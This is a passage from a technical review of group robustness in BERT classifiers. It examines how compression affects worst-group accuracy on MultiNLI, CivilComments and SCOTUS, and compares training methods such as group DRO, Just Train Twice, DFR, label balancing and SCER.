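Of the 18 altered models, 16 have lower worst-group accuracy than BERT-Base on MultiNLI, and 17 do on SCOTUS. Worst-group accuracy usually falls more than average accuracy. On MultiNLI, BERT-Tiny's average accuracy is 18 points lower than BERT-Base's, and its worst-group accuracy is 45 points lower.

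On CivilComments, 11 of the 18 compressed models have a higher worst-group accuracy than BERT-Base, and even BERT-Tiny beats it by 2 points. Gee and colleagues conclude that compression doesn't always lower accuracy on small groups, and that its effect depends on the method as well as the size of the model.

BERT-Mini, BERT-Tiny and the four-layer TinyBERT average 0.00 on SCOTUS over five runs, which means that in every run, each model got every test opinion in some group wrong. The smallest group has only three test opinions, so three errors can be enough to produce a zero. Gee and colleagues attribute the zeros to having fewer than six layers, but BERT-Small also has only four layers and scores 40.8%. The network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each word piece, fits the scores better, since it is 128 to 312 in the three models that score zero and 512 in BERT-Small. Perhaps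 the narrow models never learn to predict the rarest issue areas, such as Attorneys.

### Does BERT-Base overfit CivilComments?

Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-Base easily overfits CivilComments, learning accidental details of the training comments that don't help with new ones. A smaller model has less room to memorise, so compression would act as regularisation (any constraint on training that discourages overfitting). This idea has some precedent, as Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation greatly improved worst-group accuracy when they trained large networks with group DRO.

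Size can't explain the differences in worst-group accuracy between the quantised models. They have the same number of parameters and almost the same file size, but their worst-group accuracies on CivilComments are 35.2%, 37.0% and 60.2%.

The quantised models probably have as many weights as BERT-Base. Gee and colleagues list them with 24 million parameters, but this count seems to leave out the quantised weights. BERT's embeddings, which were not quantised, have about 24 million parameters and take up 96 MB at four bytes each. The other 85 million weights take up 85 MB at one byte each. The total of 181 MB matches the reported file sizes.

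The explanation could still hold for quantisation-aware training alone. Dynamic and static quantisation round a model's weights after training, so they can't stop it from overfitting. Quantisation-aware training adds rounding errors during fine-tuning, which could make memorising harder. This would explain why only quantisation-aware training helps, but not why the other two methods lower worst-group accuracy by 15 to 17 points.

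The results for the pruned models don't fit the overfitting explanation well either. Worst-group accuracy falls from 56.6% with 20% of heads removed to 54.6%, 53.1% and 52.9% as more are removed. If removing heads prevents overfitting, we might expect removing more of them to help more, at least up to a point.

These differences may be mostly noise, though. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, trained DistilBERT on CivilComments three times and found a standard deviation of 6.8 points in worst-group accuracy. Their groups were based on the separate identities, so the figure may not apply exactly here. If Gee and colleagues' runs varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of $6.8\sqrt{2/5} \approx 4.3$ points. Apart from the three quantised models, every altered model is within 4.5 points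 of BERT-Base. The 11 improvements are also not independent, because they are all measured against the same BERT-Base score. If chance made that score a few points too low, correcting it would remove most of them.

A more direct test of overfitting would compare each group's accuracy on the training and test comments. If the explanation is right, BERT-Base should do much better on toxic comments it has seen than on new ones, and this difference should shrink in the compressed models. Gee and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training data.

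In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same five sizes of BERT, from Tiny to Base, for longer. With the original mix of labels, larger models did no better on the worst CivilComments group, and sometimes did worse. With a suitable method of balancing toxic and harmless comments, larger models generally did better, although accuracy fell slightly once they fitted the training set perfectly. Overfitting therefore seems to have some effect, but much of the apparent advantage of small models depends on label imbalance.

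### How readily a model answers "toxic"

Another possibility is that compression changes how readily a model labels comments toxic. Raising a model's toxicity scores has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The model catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones, and it is no better at telling them apart. Worst-group accuracy would rise because the worst group consists of toxic comments.

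We can be sure of this last point for BERT-Base and the quantised models, which all have an average accuracy above 92%. Harmless comments that mention an identity make up 35% of the test set, and those that mention none make up 54%, so an accuracy of 60% in either group would put the average below 87%.

Static quantisation and quantisation-aware training have almost equal average accuracies, at 92.4% and 92.5%, but their worst-group accuracies are 35.2% and 60.2%. The test set has 15,224 toxic comments. If accuracy differs by the same 25 points in both toxic groups, quantisation-aware training correctly flags about 3,800 more of them. But it gets only about 130 more comments right overall, so it must also flag about 3,700 more harmless ones. This looks much more like a difference in how often the models predict "toxic" than in how well they distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

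The same reasoning applies to the smaller gains. Compared with BERT-Base, BERT-Mini has a worst-group accuracy 4.2 points higher and an average accuracy 0.4 points lower. If accuracy rose by 4.2 points in both toxic groups, BERT-Mini would catch about 650 more toxic comments and flag nearly 1,200 more harmless ones.

Seo and Han show how large this effect can be. They multiplied a trained model's score for each label by that label's own constant, then chose the label with the highest result. With two labels, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. They chose the constants on validation data with group annotations and didn't retrain the model. On CivilComments, this raised DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy from 54.5% to 65.5%. This 11-point gain is larger than that of any compressed model in Gee and colleagues' experiment.

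To decide between the explanations, we would need to compare the models over the whole range of thresholds. Seo and Han's "robust coverage" does this. Let $s$ be a choice of constants, and let $\text{WGA}(s)$ and $\text{Acc}(s)$ be the worst-group and average accuracy it produces. Robust coverage is then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=0}^{D-1} \max_{s} \left\{ \text{WGA}(s) : \text{Acc}(s) \geq \frac{d}{D} \right\}$$

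with $D = 1{,}000$. For each minimum level of average accuracy, it takes the best worst-group accuracy that the model can reach, then averages the results. If a compressed model and BERT-Base had about the same coverage, compression would only have moved the threshold. If the compressed model had clearly higher coverage, it would have learned something that separates toxic from harmless comments better in the weak groups. Gee and colleagues report each model at a single threshold, so their results can't settle the question. For the quantised models, though, a shifted threshold seems the better explanation.

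### MultiNLI with two labels

Gee and colleagues also made three simpler versions of MultiNLI, each without one of its labels, to test whether compressed models do badly because they have too many groups to fit. Smaller models still tended to have lower worst-group accuracy, so the number of groups is probably not the main cause.

The results also indicate where BERT-Base makes its errors. The table's second column, calculated from the training counts, shows how strongly a negation word predicts one of the two remaining labels.

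| Labels kept | Pairs with a negation word | BERT-Base average | BERT-Base worst group | BERT-Tiny worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction and entailment | 88% contradiction | 92.54 | 85.24 | 64.22 |
| Contradiction and neutral | 85% contradiction | 86.74 | 67.80 | 14.08 |
| Entailment and neutral | 57% neutral | 87.70 | 84.52 | 68.36 |

The worst-group score is low only when the model has to tell contradiction from neutral. A strong correlation isn't enough to cause this, because negation words predict contradiction slightly better when the other label is entailment, and BERT-Base still gets 85.2% on that pair. A difficult distinction isn't enough either, because average accuracy is about the same for entailment and neutral as for contradiction and neutral, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 3 points for the first pair and 19 for the second.

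Errors seem to require both a misleading cue and a pair of sentences that is hard to judge. The cue has little influence when the sentences clearly determine the answer, but a negation word can decide the answer when "definitely incorrect" and "might be correct" are hard to tell apart. This fits the finding in *Just Train Twice* that neutral hypotheses with a negation word are the worst group.

BERT-Tiny's worst-group accuracy is only 14.1% when the labels are contradiction and neutral. Random guessing would get about 50%, so something in that group's sentence pairs, most likely negation, leads the model to the wrong label.

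### Pruning and word overlap

Compression can also increase a model's reliance on cues that the six MultiNLI groups don't track. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned compressed BERT models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the word-overlap test, where guessing gets 50%. When they removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, accuracy on MultiNLI stayed within 0.2 points of the original 84.2%, but accuracy on HANS fell from 59.8% to between 53.7% and 55.5%, depending on the run.

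DistilBERT scored 51.2% on HANS. Two other six-layer networks that Du and colleagues made without distillation scored little better, at 51.6% and 52.2%. Most of DistilBERT's drop in accuracy on this test therefore probably comes from its size rather than from distillation.

Results on HANS and on the negation groups can move in opposite directions. In an additional experiment, Gee and colleagues pruned 40% of individual weights instead of whole heads, and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 64.1% to 67.3%. When Du and colleagues pruned 40% of the weights, accuracy on HANS fell from 59.8% to 54.7%. The training procedures differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but whether moderate pruning appears to make a model more robust may depend on which of the two tests is used.

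### Why TinyBERT beats its teacher on MultiNLI

The six-layer TinyBERT has the highest worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, 72.7%, almost 9 points above BERT-Base. This is odd because TinyBERT was trained to imitate BERT-Base and has only 67 million parameters. It has no such advantage on the other datasets, and on SCOTUS its worst-group accuracy is 29.8%.

TinyBERT's training has two stages. In the first, general distillation, the student learns to imitate BERT on ordinary text. In the second, task-specific distillation, it learns to imitate a BERT already fine-tuned for a particular task, using an enlarged version of that task's training data. Jiao and colleagues say that a student trained only in the general stage usually does worse than BERT. Gee and colleagues downloaded a TinyBERT model labeled as general.

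Gee and colleagues repeated the general distillation themselves on Wikipedia text. Their TinyBERT got 77.8% on average and 54.0% in the worst group on MultiNLI, far below the downloaded model's 85.3% and 72.7%. They also varied which of the teacher's internal values the student copied (attention matrices, hidden states or embeddings), but no combination came close to the downloaded model. They suspect that the published weights had already been through distillation on MultiNLI.

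An earlier result seems to count against this. In *MiniLM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the public six-layer TinyBERT and got 83.5% on MultiNLI's official development set, compared with 84.5% for BERT-Base. If the weights contained extra knowledge of MultiNLI, we might expect TinyBERT to do better on that set too.

Different splits of MultiNLI could explain why the two results differ. Gee and colleagues used the split from Sagawa and colleagues, who had pooled and shuffled the official training and development sets. About 95% of the pooled pairs, and so about 95% of the test pairs, come from the official training set. If TinyBERT was distilled on that set, it would already have been trained on most of Gee and colleagues' test pairs, but not on the development pairs that Wang and colleagues used. It would then look better than its teacher only on the shuffled split.

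The two teams may also have downloaded different versions of the weights, so this isn't proven. But the four-layer TinyBERT shows a similar pattern. With 14 million parameters, it beats the 41-million-parameter BERT-Medium on MultiNLI, but it has the lowest average accuracy of all the models on SCOTUS. Neither TinyBERT model's MultiNLI score is good evidence that distillation improves group robustness.

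### Compressed large language models

Research on compressing large language models mostly tests for social bias or factual knowledge rather than comparing performance across groups defined by label and attribute. Its results are broadly consistent with Gee and colleagues' finding that compression's effect on subgroups varies with the method, the model and the test.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues quantised four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Differences between demographic subgroups mostly stayed about the same, but unfairness increased in tests where the model had to write out its decision. The effect varied a lot between models. One test, BBQ, measures how often a model relies on a stereotype to answer questions that the text leaves open. With 3-bit weights, a Llama model's bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0, while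 a Qwen model's stayed at 2.2.

Compression doesn't always harm rare groups most. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 11 compression methods on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The models remained more accurate on the well-known subjects unless compression made them fail almost completely, but on the main test they usually lost a smaller share of their original accuracy on the obscure ones. These groups are of a different kind from those in CivilComments.

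Overall scores can hide changes in subgroups. In one test by Wu and colleagues, quantising a model to 3 bits made it about 6 points more likely to prefer stereotypical answers about men and about 4 points less likely to prefer them about women, so the overall score hardly changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes similar findings for quantisation, where overall bias changed by less than 2% but differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%. The smallest subgroups are again hard to measure. Wu and colleagues estimated that one pruned model's preference for stereotypes about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −17 to +74.

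Studies differ on whether pruning or quantisation is riskier. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons on large language models that found pruning more harmful. On CivilComments, Gee and colleagues found that quantisation after training damaged the worst group far more than pruning did. Retraining may explain the difference. Their pruned BERT models could recover through further fine-tuning, whereas developers often prune large language models without retraining them.

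The data used to guide pruning also matters. Some methods run a small sample of text through the model to decide which weights to remove. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (2026) compared such samples for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, treating general text, rare code, rare knowledge and safety-related text as groups. Compared with a sample of ordinary web text, a sample balanced across these groups reduced the damage to the worst group by 21.7% with one pruning method and 31.5% with another.

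## Training for the worst group: group DRO and later methods

Gee and colleagues used the groups only to evaluate their models, whereas group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) also uses them during training. Sagawa and colleagues developed the version that later work on MultiNLI and CivilComments usually uses as its baseline. This version requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model classifies new texts without one.

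### From the average loss to the worst group's loss

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO computes the average loss separately in each group and minimises the highest of these averages:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. A group's size no longer decides how much it matters. If MultiNLI's 1,521 entailments with a negation word have a higher average loss than the 67,376 without one, the model has to improve on the 1,521.

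"Robust" here means robust to changes in the mix of groups. If future data contain the same groups in unknown proportions, the expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low expected loss under any mix, but this is not guaranteed if the texts within a group change.

The maximum is awkward to train on directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$, with all weights non-negative and adding up to 1, and solve

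$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same problem, since the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. But it allows the weights to shift gradually while the model trains. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw one training example from it.
2. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
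3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model, scaling the usual step by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. In practice, the algorithm processes small batches rather than single examples. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that their own version converges for convex losses, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, but BERT's loss is not convex.

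Take two groups, contradictions with a negation word and neutral hypotheses with one. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The algorithm draws a neutral example, and the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2, for a loss of about 1.6. The new weight of the neutral group is

$$q_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 1.6}}{0.5\,e^{0.1 \times 1.6} + 0.5} = \frac{0.587}{1.087} \approx 0.54$$

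and the contradiction group's weight falls to 0.46. The model then takes a step on the neutral example at 0.54 times the normal size. If the next draw is a contradiction with a loss of 0.2, that group's weight recovers only from 0.460 to 0.465. With the losses stuck at these values, ten draws from each group would bring the weights to 0.80 and 0.20. Normally the loss on neutral examples falls as the model learns from them, so the weights shift more slowly.

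### Why group DRO needs early stopping

BERT has enough parameters to fit almost every pair in the MultiNLI training set. When Sagawa and colleagues trained it the standard way until the loss was close to zero, its training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On the test set, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group, and group DRO did no better.

If the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is also close to zero in every group, so a model that is optimal for standard training is already optimal for group DRO. The group weights stop changing, since $\exp(0) = 1$, and the gradients vanish. The model still makes many errors on test examples from the worst group, but the training losses no longer reflect them.

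Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data, before the model can fit every example. The model then has to do worse on some training examples than on others, and which ones depends on the training method. Standard training loses accuracy in small groups because they add little to the average, while group DRO avoids this. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.0% under standard training and 77.7% under group DRO. Early stopping alone raised the standard model's accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.0%, and group DRO alone brought no improvement, so the gain came from combining them.

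Random variation in the test set can't explain a gain of almost 12 points, since the standard error of each score is at most about 1.6 points even in the smallest group.

Group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group but lowers average accuracy. *Just Train Twice* reports average accuracies of 82.4% for standard training and 81.4% for group DRO, a net loss of about 1,200 correct answers on 123,712 test pairs. Accuracy on neutral hypotheses with a negation word rose from 67.9% to at least 77.7%, which is at least 110 more correct answers in that group. This is worthwhile if the mix of groups may change or if errors in the rare group are especially harmful, but not if future data will look like the training data and all errors matter equally.

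Sagawa and colleagues also tried restraining the model with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which helped on two image datasets but not on MultiNLI. Because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, they also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant they tuned. This helped on images too, but they didn't test it on MultiNLI.

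### Fixed group weights

A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size, or samples equally from every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that on MultiNLI this did worse than standard training, both on average and in the worst group. They think it overemphasised the rare group. Inverse-size weights favour the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, although models trained the standard way do worse on neutral hypotheses with a negation word. Group DRO instead gives more weight to groups with higher loss.

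There may be no fixed group weights that lead to the same solution as group DRO. Suppose a network can end up in one of three states, with losses on two groups of 0 and 1 in the first, 1 and 0 in the second, and 0.6 and 0.6 in the third. Group DRO would choose the third state because its worst group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 in the others. Minimizing a weighted average loss would never lead to that state, because for any fixed weights that sum to 1, the first or second state has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and show that it can't occur when the loss is convex.

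Still, the failure on MultiNLI may have depended on the training settings. *Change Is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods. In its results, as reprinted by Park and colleagues, resampling raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 72.3%. The resampling must have been by group, since MultiNLI's three labels are already equally common.

### Just Train Twice: using a model's own errors

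Labelling the attribute of every training example can be expensive, especially when people have to do it, as with the identities in CivilComments. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs no group labels for the training set. It trains a standard model for a short time and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, the error set $E$. It then trains the final model on all the examples, counting each error $\lambda$ times:

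$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

JTT assumes that a briefly trained model has mostly learned the easy cue, so its errors are the examples where the cue misleads. This is only loosely true in MultiNLI. Neutral hypotheses with a negation word were 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, but made up only 2.2% of the error set. The published percentages imply that the error set held about 30% of all training pairs, so JTT gave extra weight to many pairs unrelated to negation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half of group DRO's gain, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

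JTT did much better on CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy over the sixteen groups from 57.4% to 69.3%, almost as high as group DRO's 69.9%. But this gain may have had little to do with the identity cue. The same kind of calculation puts the error set at about 11% of the training comments, which is also the share of comments that are toxic. We would expect this if the briefly trained model labeled almost every comment "not toxic", so that its errors were the toxic comments. JTT would then amount to giving toxic comments more weight.

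*Just Train Twice* notes that balancing the two labels gives about the same worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as group DRO. This agrees with *WILDS*, which reported 69.2% for label balancing without identity annotations. Knowing which comments mention an identity therefore seems to add less than a point to worst-group accuracy.

JTT still needs group labels for the validation set, to choose the length of the first training run and the value of $\lambda$. Choosing these two settings by average accuracy instead lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 and 40 points on two image datasets.

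The gains also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues found that JTT improved worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points on MultiNLI and only 0.6 points on CivilComments.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), devised by Kirichenko and colleagues, replaces only the output layer of a network trained in the standard way. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a held-out set with equally many examples from every group. It does this ten times with different balanced samples and averages the weights to make the result more stable.

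The method needs group labels only for the held-out set, which can be small. MultiNLI's validation set has 613 entailments with a negation word, according to LaBonte and colleagues, so a set balanced across the six groups can have at most 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs. The method uses these pairs to fit the output layer's 2,304 weights.

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to test whether group DRO teaches a network to extract better information from the text. If it does, its advantage over standard training should remain after both networks get a new output layer. On their image and text datasets, the advantage mostly disappeared, with group DRO and the other robust methods beating standard training by no more than 1 to 2 points after DFR. The researchers conclude that these methods mainly change how the output layer weighs the information, not what the network extracts.

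If that is right, a standard-trained model with a low worst-group score may already have most of what it needs to do better. This would mean that a model can learn the proper grounds for a label and still give the cue too much weight.

The conclusion looks less secure for MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues found that DFR reached only 68.5% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 66.8% for standard training and 76.0% for group DRO. If the output layer were the only problem, DFR should come much closer to group DRO. Perhaps a few thousand balanced pairs are too few to fit the new layer well. On CivilComments, DFR reached 69.6%, close to group DRO's 70.6%.

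### Balancing labels, and when it backfires

Balancing the labels requires no group annotations at all in training, but the way of balancing makes a large difference. LaBonte and colleagues compared three:

- Subsetting discards examples of the more common label until both labels are equally frequent. On CivilComments, this removes about 208,000 of the 238,523 harmless comments.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws both labels equally often, so each toxic comment comes up about 7.8 times as often as each harmless one.
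- Upweighting draws examples as usual but multiplies the loss on toxic comments by about 7.8.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, and with unlimited data all three should lead to the same model. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes through CivilComments and tracked its accuracy on the four groups. Under upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing. They think the model overfits the toxic comments that mention no identity, because there are only 12,731 of these and it trains on them repeatedly. Stopping early seems to prevent most of the damage, as it does for group DRO.

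Subsetting avoids the repetition but discards most of the data. It can also do harm when the more common label contains a small group, because that group shrinks too. This isn't a problem in CivilComments, where 38% of harmless comments mention an identity.

LaBonte and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, 77.6%, by combining two of the methods. They discarded harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, then upsampled the toxic comments to balance the two classes. They could have chosen the 3:1 ratio without group labels, because selecting the ratio by validation accuracy on the less accurate label gives the same result.

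The balancing method also determines whether larger models improve worst-group accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues compared BERT models of different sizes, average accuracy rose with size regardless of the method, but worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose only with a suitable balancing method. On MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced, larger models did much better in the worst group, as Gee and colleagues also found. Reports that larger models are more or less robust therefore need to include how the labels were balanced.

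LaBonte and colleagues found that even after balancing the labels, the network's internal values usually varied more for the smaller group within each label than for the larger one, at least in the direction of greatest variation. The label with the largest difference often also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the gap comes from how the network represents the groups.

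### SCER: a penalty on the embeddings

Park and colleagues try to change these representations directly. Their method, SCER (Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization), adds a penalty to group DRO and needs group labels for both the training and validation sets.

SCER first averages the embeddings (the numbers that reach the output layer) of each group. It then computes two kinds of difference between these averages. $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ compares groups with the same label but different attributes, such as neutral hypotheses with and without a negation word. $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ compares groups with the same attribute but different labels. With $\beta_y$ as the output layer's weights for label $y$, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the total loss is

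$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} R(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}} R(\Delta_{\text{core}}), \qquad R(\Delta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y} \frac{\beta_y^\top \Delta}{\sqrt{\beta_y^\top \Sigma \beta_y}}$$

$R(\Delta)$ measures how strongly the label scores respond to a difference $\Delta$. The training loss rises when the scores respond to the attribute and falls when they respond to the label.

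The formula comes from a simplified case with two labels and two attribute values, where embeddings follow normal distributions and the correlation is so strong that two of the four groups are missing from the training data. Park and colleagues prove that the error rate in the worst group is then normally

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} R(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \tfrac{1}{2} R(\Delta_{\text{core}})\right)$$

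where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $R(\Delta_{\text{core}}) = 2$ and $R(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) = 1$, the error rate is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. Reducing the response to the attribute to zero lowers it to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. Real text data are a long way from this case, since neither MultiNLI nor CivilComments has a missing group.

Joshi and colleagues' objection to making models ignore negation applies to SCER to some extent, because negation is often relevant to the answer. But SCER penalises only the average effect of a negation word among examples with the same label, so the network can still combine the negation with the premise to decide what follows.

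### Scores on MultiNLI and CivilComments

The table collects results for BERT models, with those from before 2025 marked as history. The 2021 figures come from *Just Train Twice*, the 2022 figures from Izmailov and colleagues, the 2023 figures from Yang and colleagues, the 2024 figure from LaBonte and colleagues, and the 2025 figures from Park and colleagues. All MultiNLI results use the usual six groups.

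| Method | Year | MultiNLI average | MultiNLI worst | CivilComments average | CivilComments worst | CivilComments groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2021 (history) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 | 16 |
| JTT | 2021 (history) | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 | 16 |
| Group DRO | 2021 (history) | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 | 16 |
| Standard training | 2023 (history) | 80.9 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 63.7 | 16 |
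| JTT | 2023 (history) | 80.9 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 16 |
| DFR | 2023 (history) | 81.7 | 68.5 | 83.3 | 69.6 | 16 |
| Resampling | 2023 (history) | 77.2 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 16 |
| Group DRO | 2023 (history) | 81.1 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 70.6 | 16 |
| SCER | 2025 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 74.0 | 16 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 2022 (history) | – | 73.5 | – | 80.4 | 4 |
| Subsetting plus upsampling | 2024 (history) | – | – | – | 77.6 | 4 |
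| SCER | 2025 | – | 77.9 | – | 82.9 | 4 |

Scores computed over four groups are not comparable with scores computed over sixteen. The 2021 group DRO model was tested on sixteen groups but trained on four, because the algorithm isn't designed for overlapping groups. CivilComments averages are lower from 2023 onwards, probably because they come from the version of the data that leaves out comments without an identity.

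SCER has the highest worst-group score in each comparison, but often by very little. On MultiNLI, it beats the 2023 group DRO result by 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 over three runs. On CivilComments with sixteen groups, it beats plain resampling by 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. It beats early-stopped group DRO on MultiNLI by 4.4 points, but Sagawa and colleagues reached 77.7% with group DRO in 2019, 0.2 points below SCER's best result.

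Group DRO's score on MultiNLI ranges from 73.5% to 77.7% across papers. This 4.2-point spread is larger than the difference between group DRO and SCER in the closest comparison. Training details such as the stopping point seem to matter about as much as the choice between these two methods.

### Little or no gain on the Supreme Court corpus

Chalkidis and colleagues got a very different result when they tested such methods on SCOTUS. Besides group DRO, they tried drawing equally many opinions from each group, and three methods that try to make the model work the same way in every group:

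- V-REx adds the variance of the group losses to the standard loss, which penalises a model for having a higher loss in some groups than in others.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for internal features on which the same output layer is the best one for every group.
- Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from the network's internal values, and penalises the network when that classifier succeeds.

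The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the groups and in the worst group.

| Method | Respondent type, average | Respondent type, worst | Decision direction, average | Decision direction, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.1 | 70.8 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Balanced group sampling | 75.2 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.5 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| V-REx | 73.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
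| IRM | 73.4 | 68.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| Adversarial removal | 56.9 | 53.1 | 41.0 | 40.3 |

The largest gain in the worst group is 0.8 points, for group DRO on respondent type. Two difficult opinions from a rare issue area can change macro-F1 by several points, so a gain this small is no real evidence of an improvement.

Adversarial removal sharply lowered the worst-group score for decision direction. It was still the fairest method for direction by the measure of disparity in *FairLex*, because the model became almost equally bad at liberal and conservative decisions. The score may have fallen because direction depends on the issue as well as the outcome. A network trained to remove information about whether a decision was liberal may also lose information about what the case was about. This can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial removal also lowered the worst-group score on most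 of the other attributes in *FairLex*, though by less. A badly tuned penalty could have the same effect.

Chalkidis and colleagues argue that these methods improve the worst group in controlled experiments but fail under more realistic conditions, where both groups and labels are imbalanced and their distributions change over time. This doesn't explain the SCOTUS results very well, because the two directions are almost equally common and their mix of issue areas hardly changed over time. MultiNLI's groups are far more imbalanced, yet group DRO works well there. CivilComments has both imbalanced groups and imbalanced labels.

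How the groups were defined seems more important. Each *FairLex* group pools all the issue areas, so group DRO can only shift weight between liberal and conservative decisions. If a model does badly on liberal decisions because it rarely recognises privacy cases, giving all liberal decisions more weight will hardly help, since privacy cases remain just as rare among them.

The training set may also be too small. A network can fit 7,417 opinions more easily than 206,175 sentence pairs, and if it fits them almost perfectly, group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce in any group. Chalkidis and colleagues would then have had the same problem that Sagawa and colleagues solved with early stopping.

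Results on the other *FairLex* datasets are mixed. On Swiss court cases grouped by language, group DRO raised the worst-group score from 65.0 to 69.9. The weakest language was Italian, with 5% of the training cases, so giving a rare group more weight could help. But when the same cases were grouped by region, group DRO lowered the score from 63.9 to 60.2, although the weakest region had only 3% of the cases. So group DRO doesn't always help when the weakest group is rare.

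### What a gain from reweighting means

Group DRO, JTT and balancing all change how much different examples count in training. They can help when a model does badly on a group because standard training gave that group too little weight. On MultiNLI, the underweighted examples are those where the negation word suggests the wrong label, which is the case group DRO was designed for. On CivilComments, they are mostly toxic comments in general, which is why balancing the labels works about as well. On SCOTUS with two directions, standard training underweights neither group.

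The same gain can therefore have different causes. When group DRO adds 12 points on CivilComments, the model may just be predicting "toxic" more often and may still rely on identity mentions. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.9% at the same time, which is about 5,000 more errors on the test set. Seo and Han got a similar gain for DistilBERT by rescaling the scores of a trained model, which doesn't change how the model processes a comment.

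The lack of improvement on SCOTUS is equally ambiguous, since it doesn't show that models ignore the respondent's name or the direction of the decision. A gain against one cue also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. The DeBERTa model that Paranjape and colleagues trained against negation was no better at handling word overlap.

Someone could repeat the SCOTUS experiment with the 22 groups that combine issue area and direction, which would at least let group DRO give more weight to rare issue areas. But the smallest of these groups has only 29 training opinions. Drawing equally from all 22 groups would repeat each of those opinions about 12 times in every 7,417 draws, which risks the kind of overfitting that LaBonte and colleagues saw on CivilComments. There would also be only three test opinions for checking whether the approach had worked.

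## Editing the cue out of the text to see whether a model relies on it

A better score after reweighting doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on a cue. The direct test is still to edit the cue out of the text and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test in UNMASK, which finds possible cues, checks whether a trained classifier depends on them, and uses them to retrain the classifier. They applied it to BERT and to RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text.

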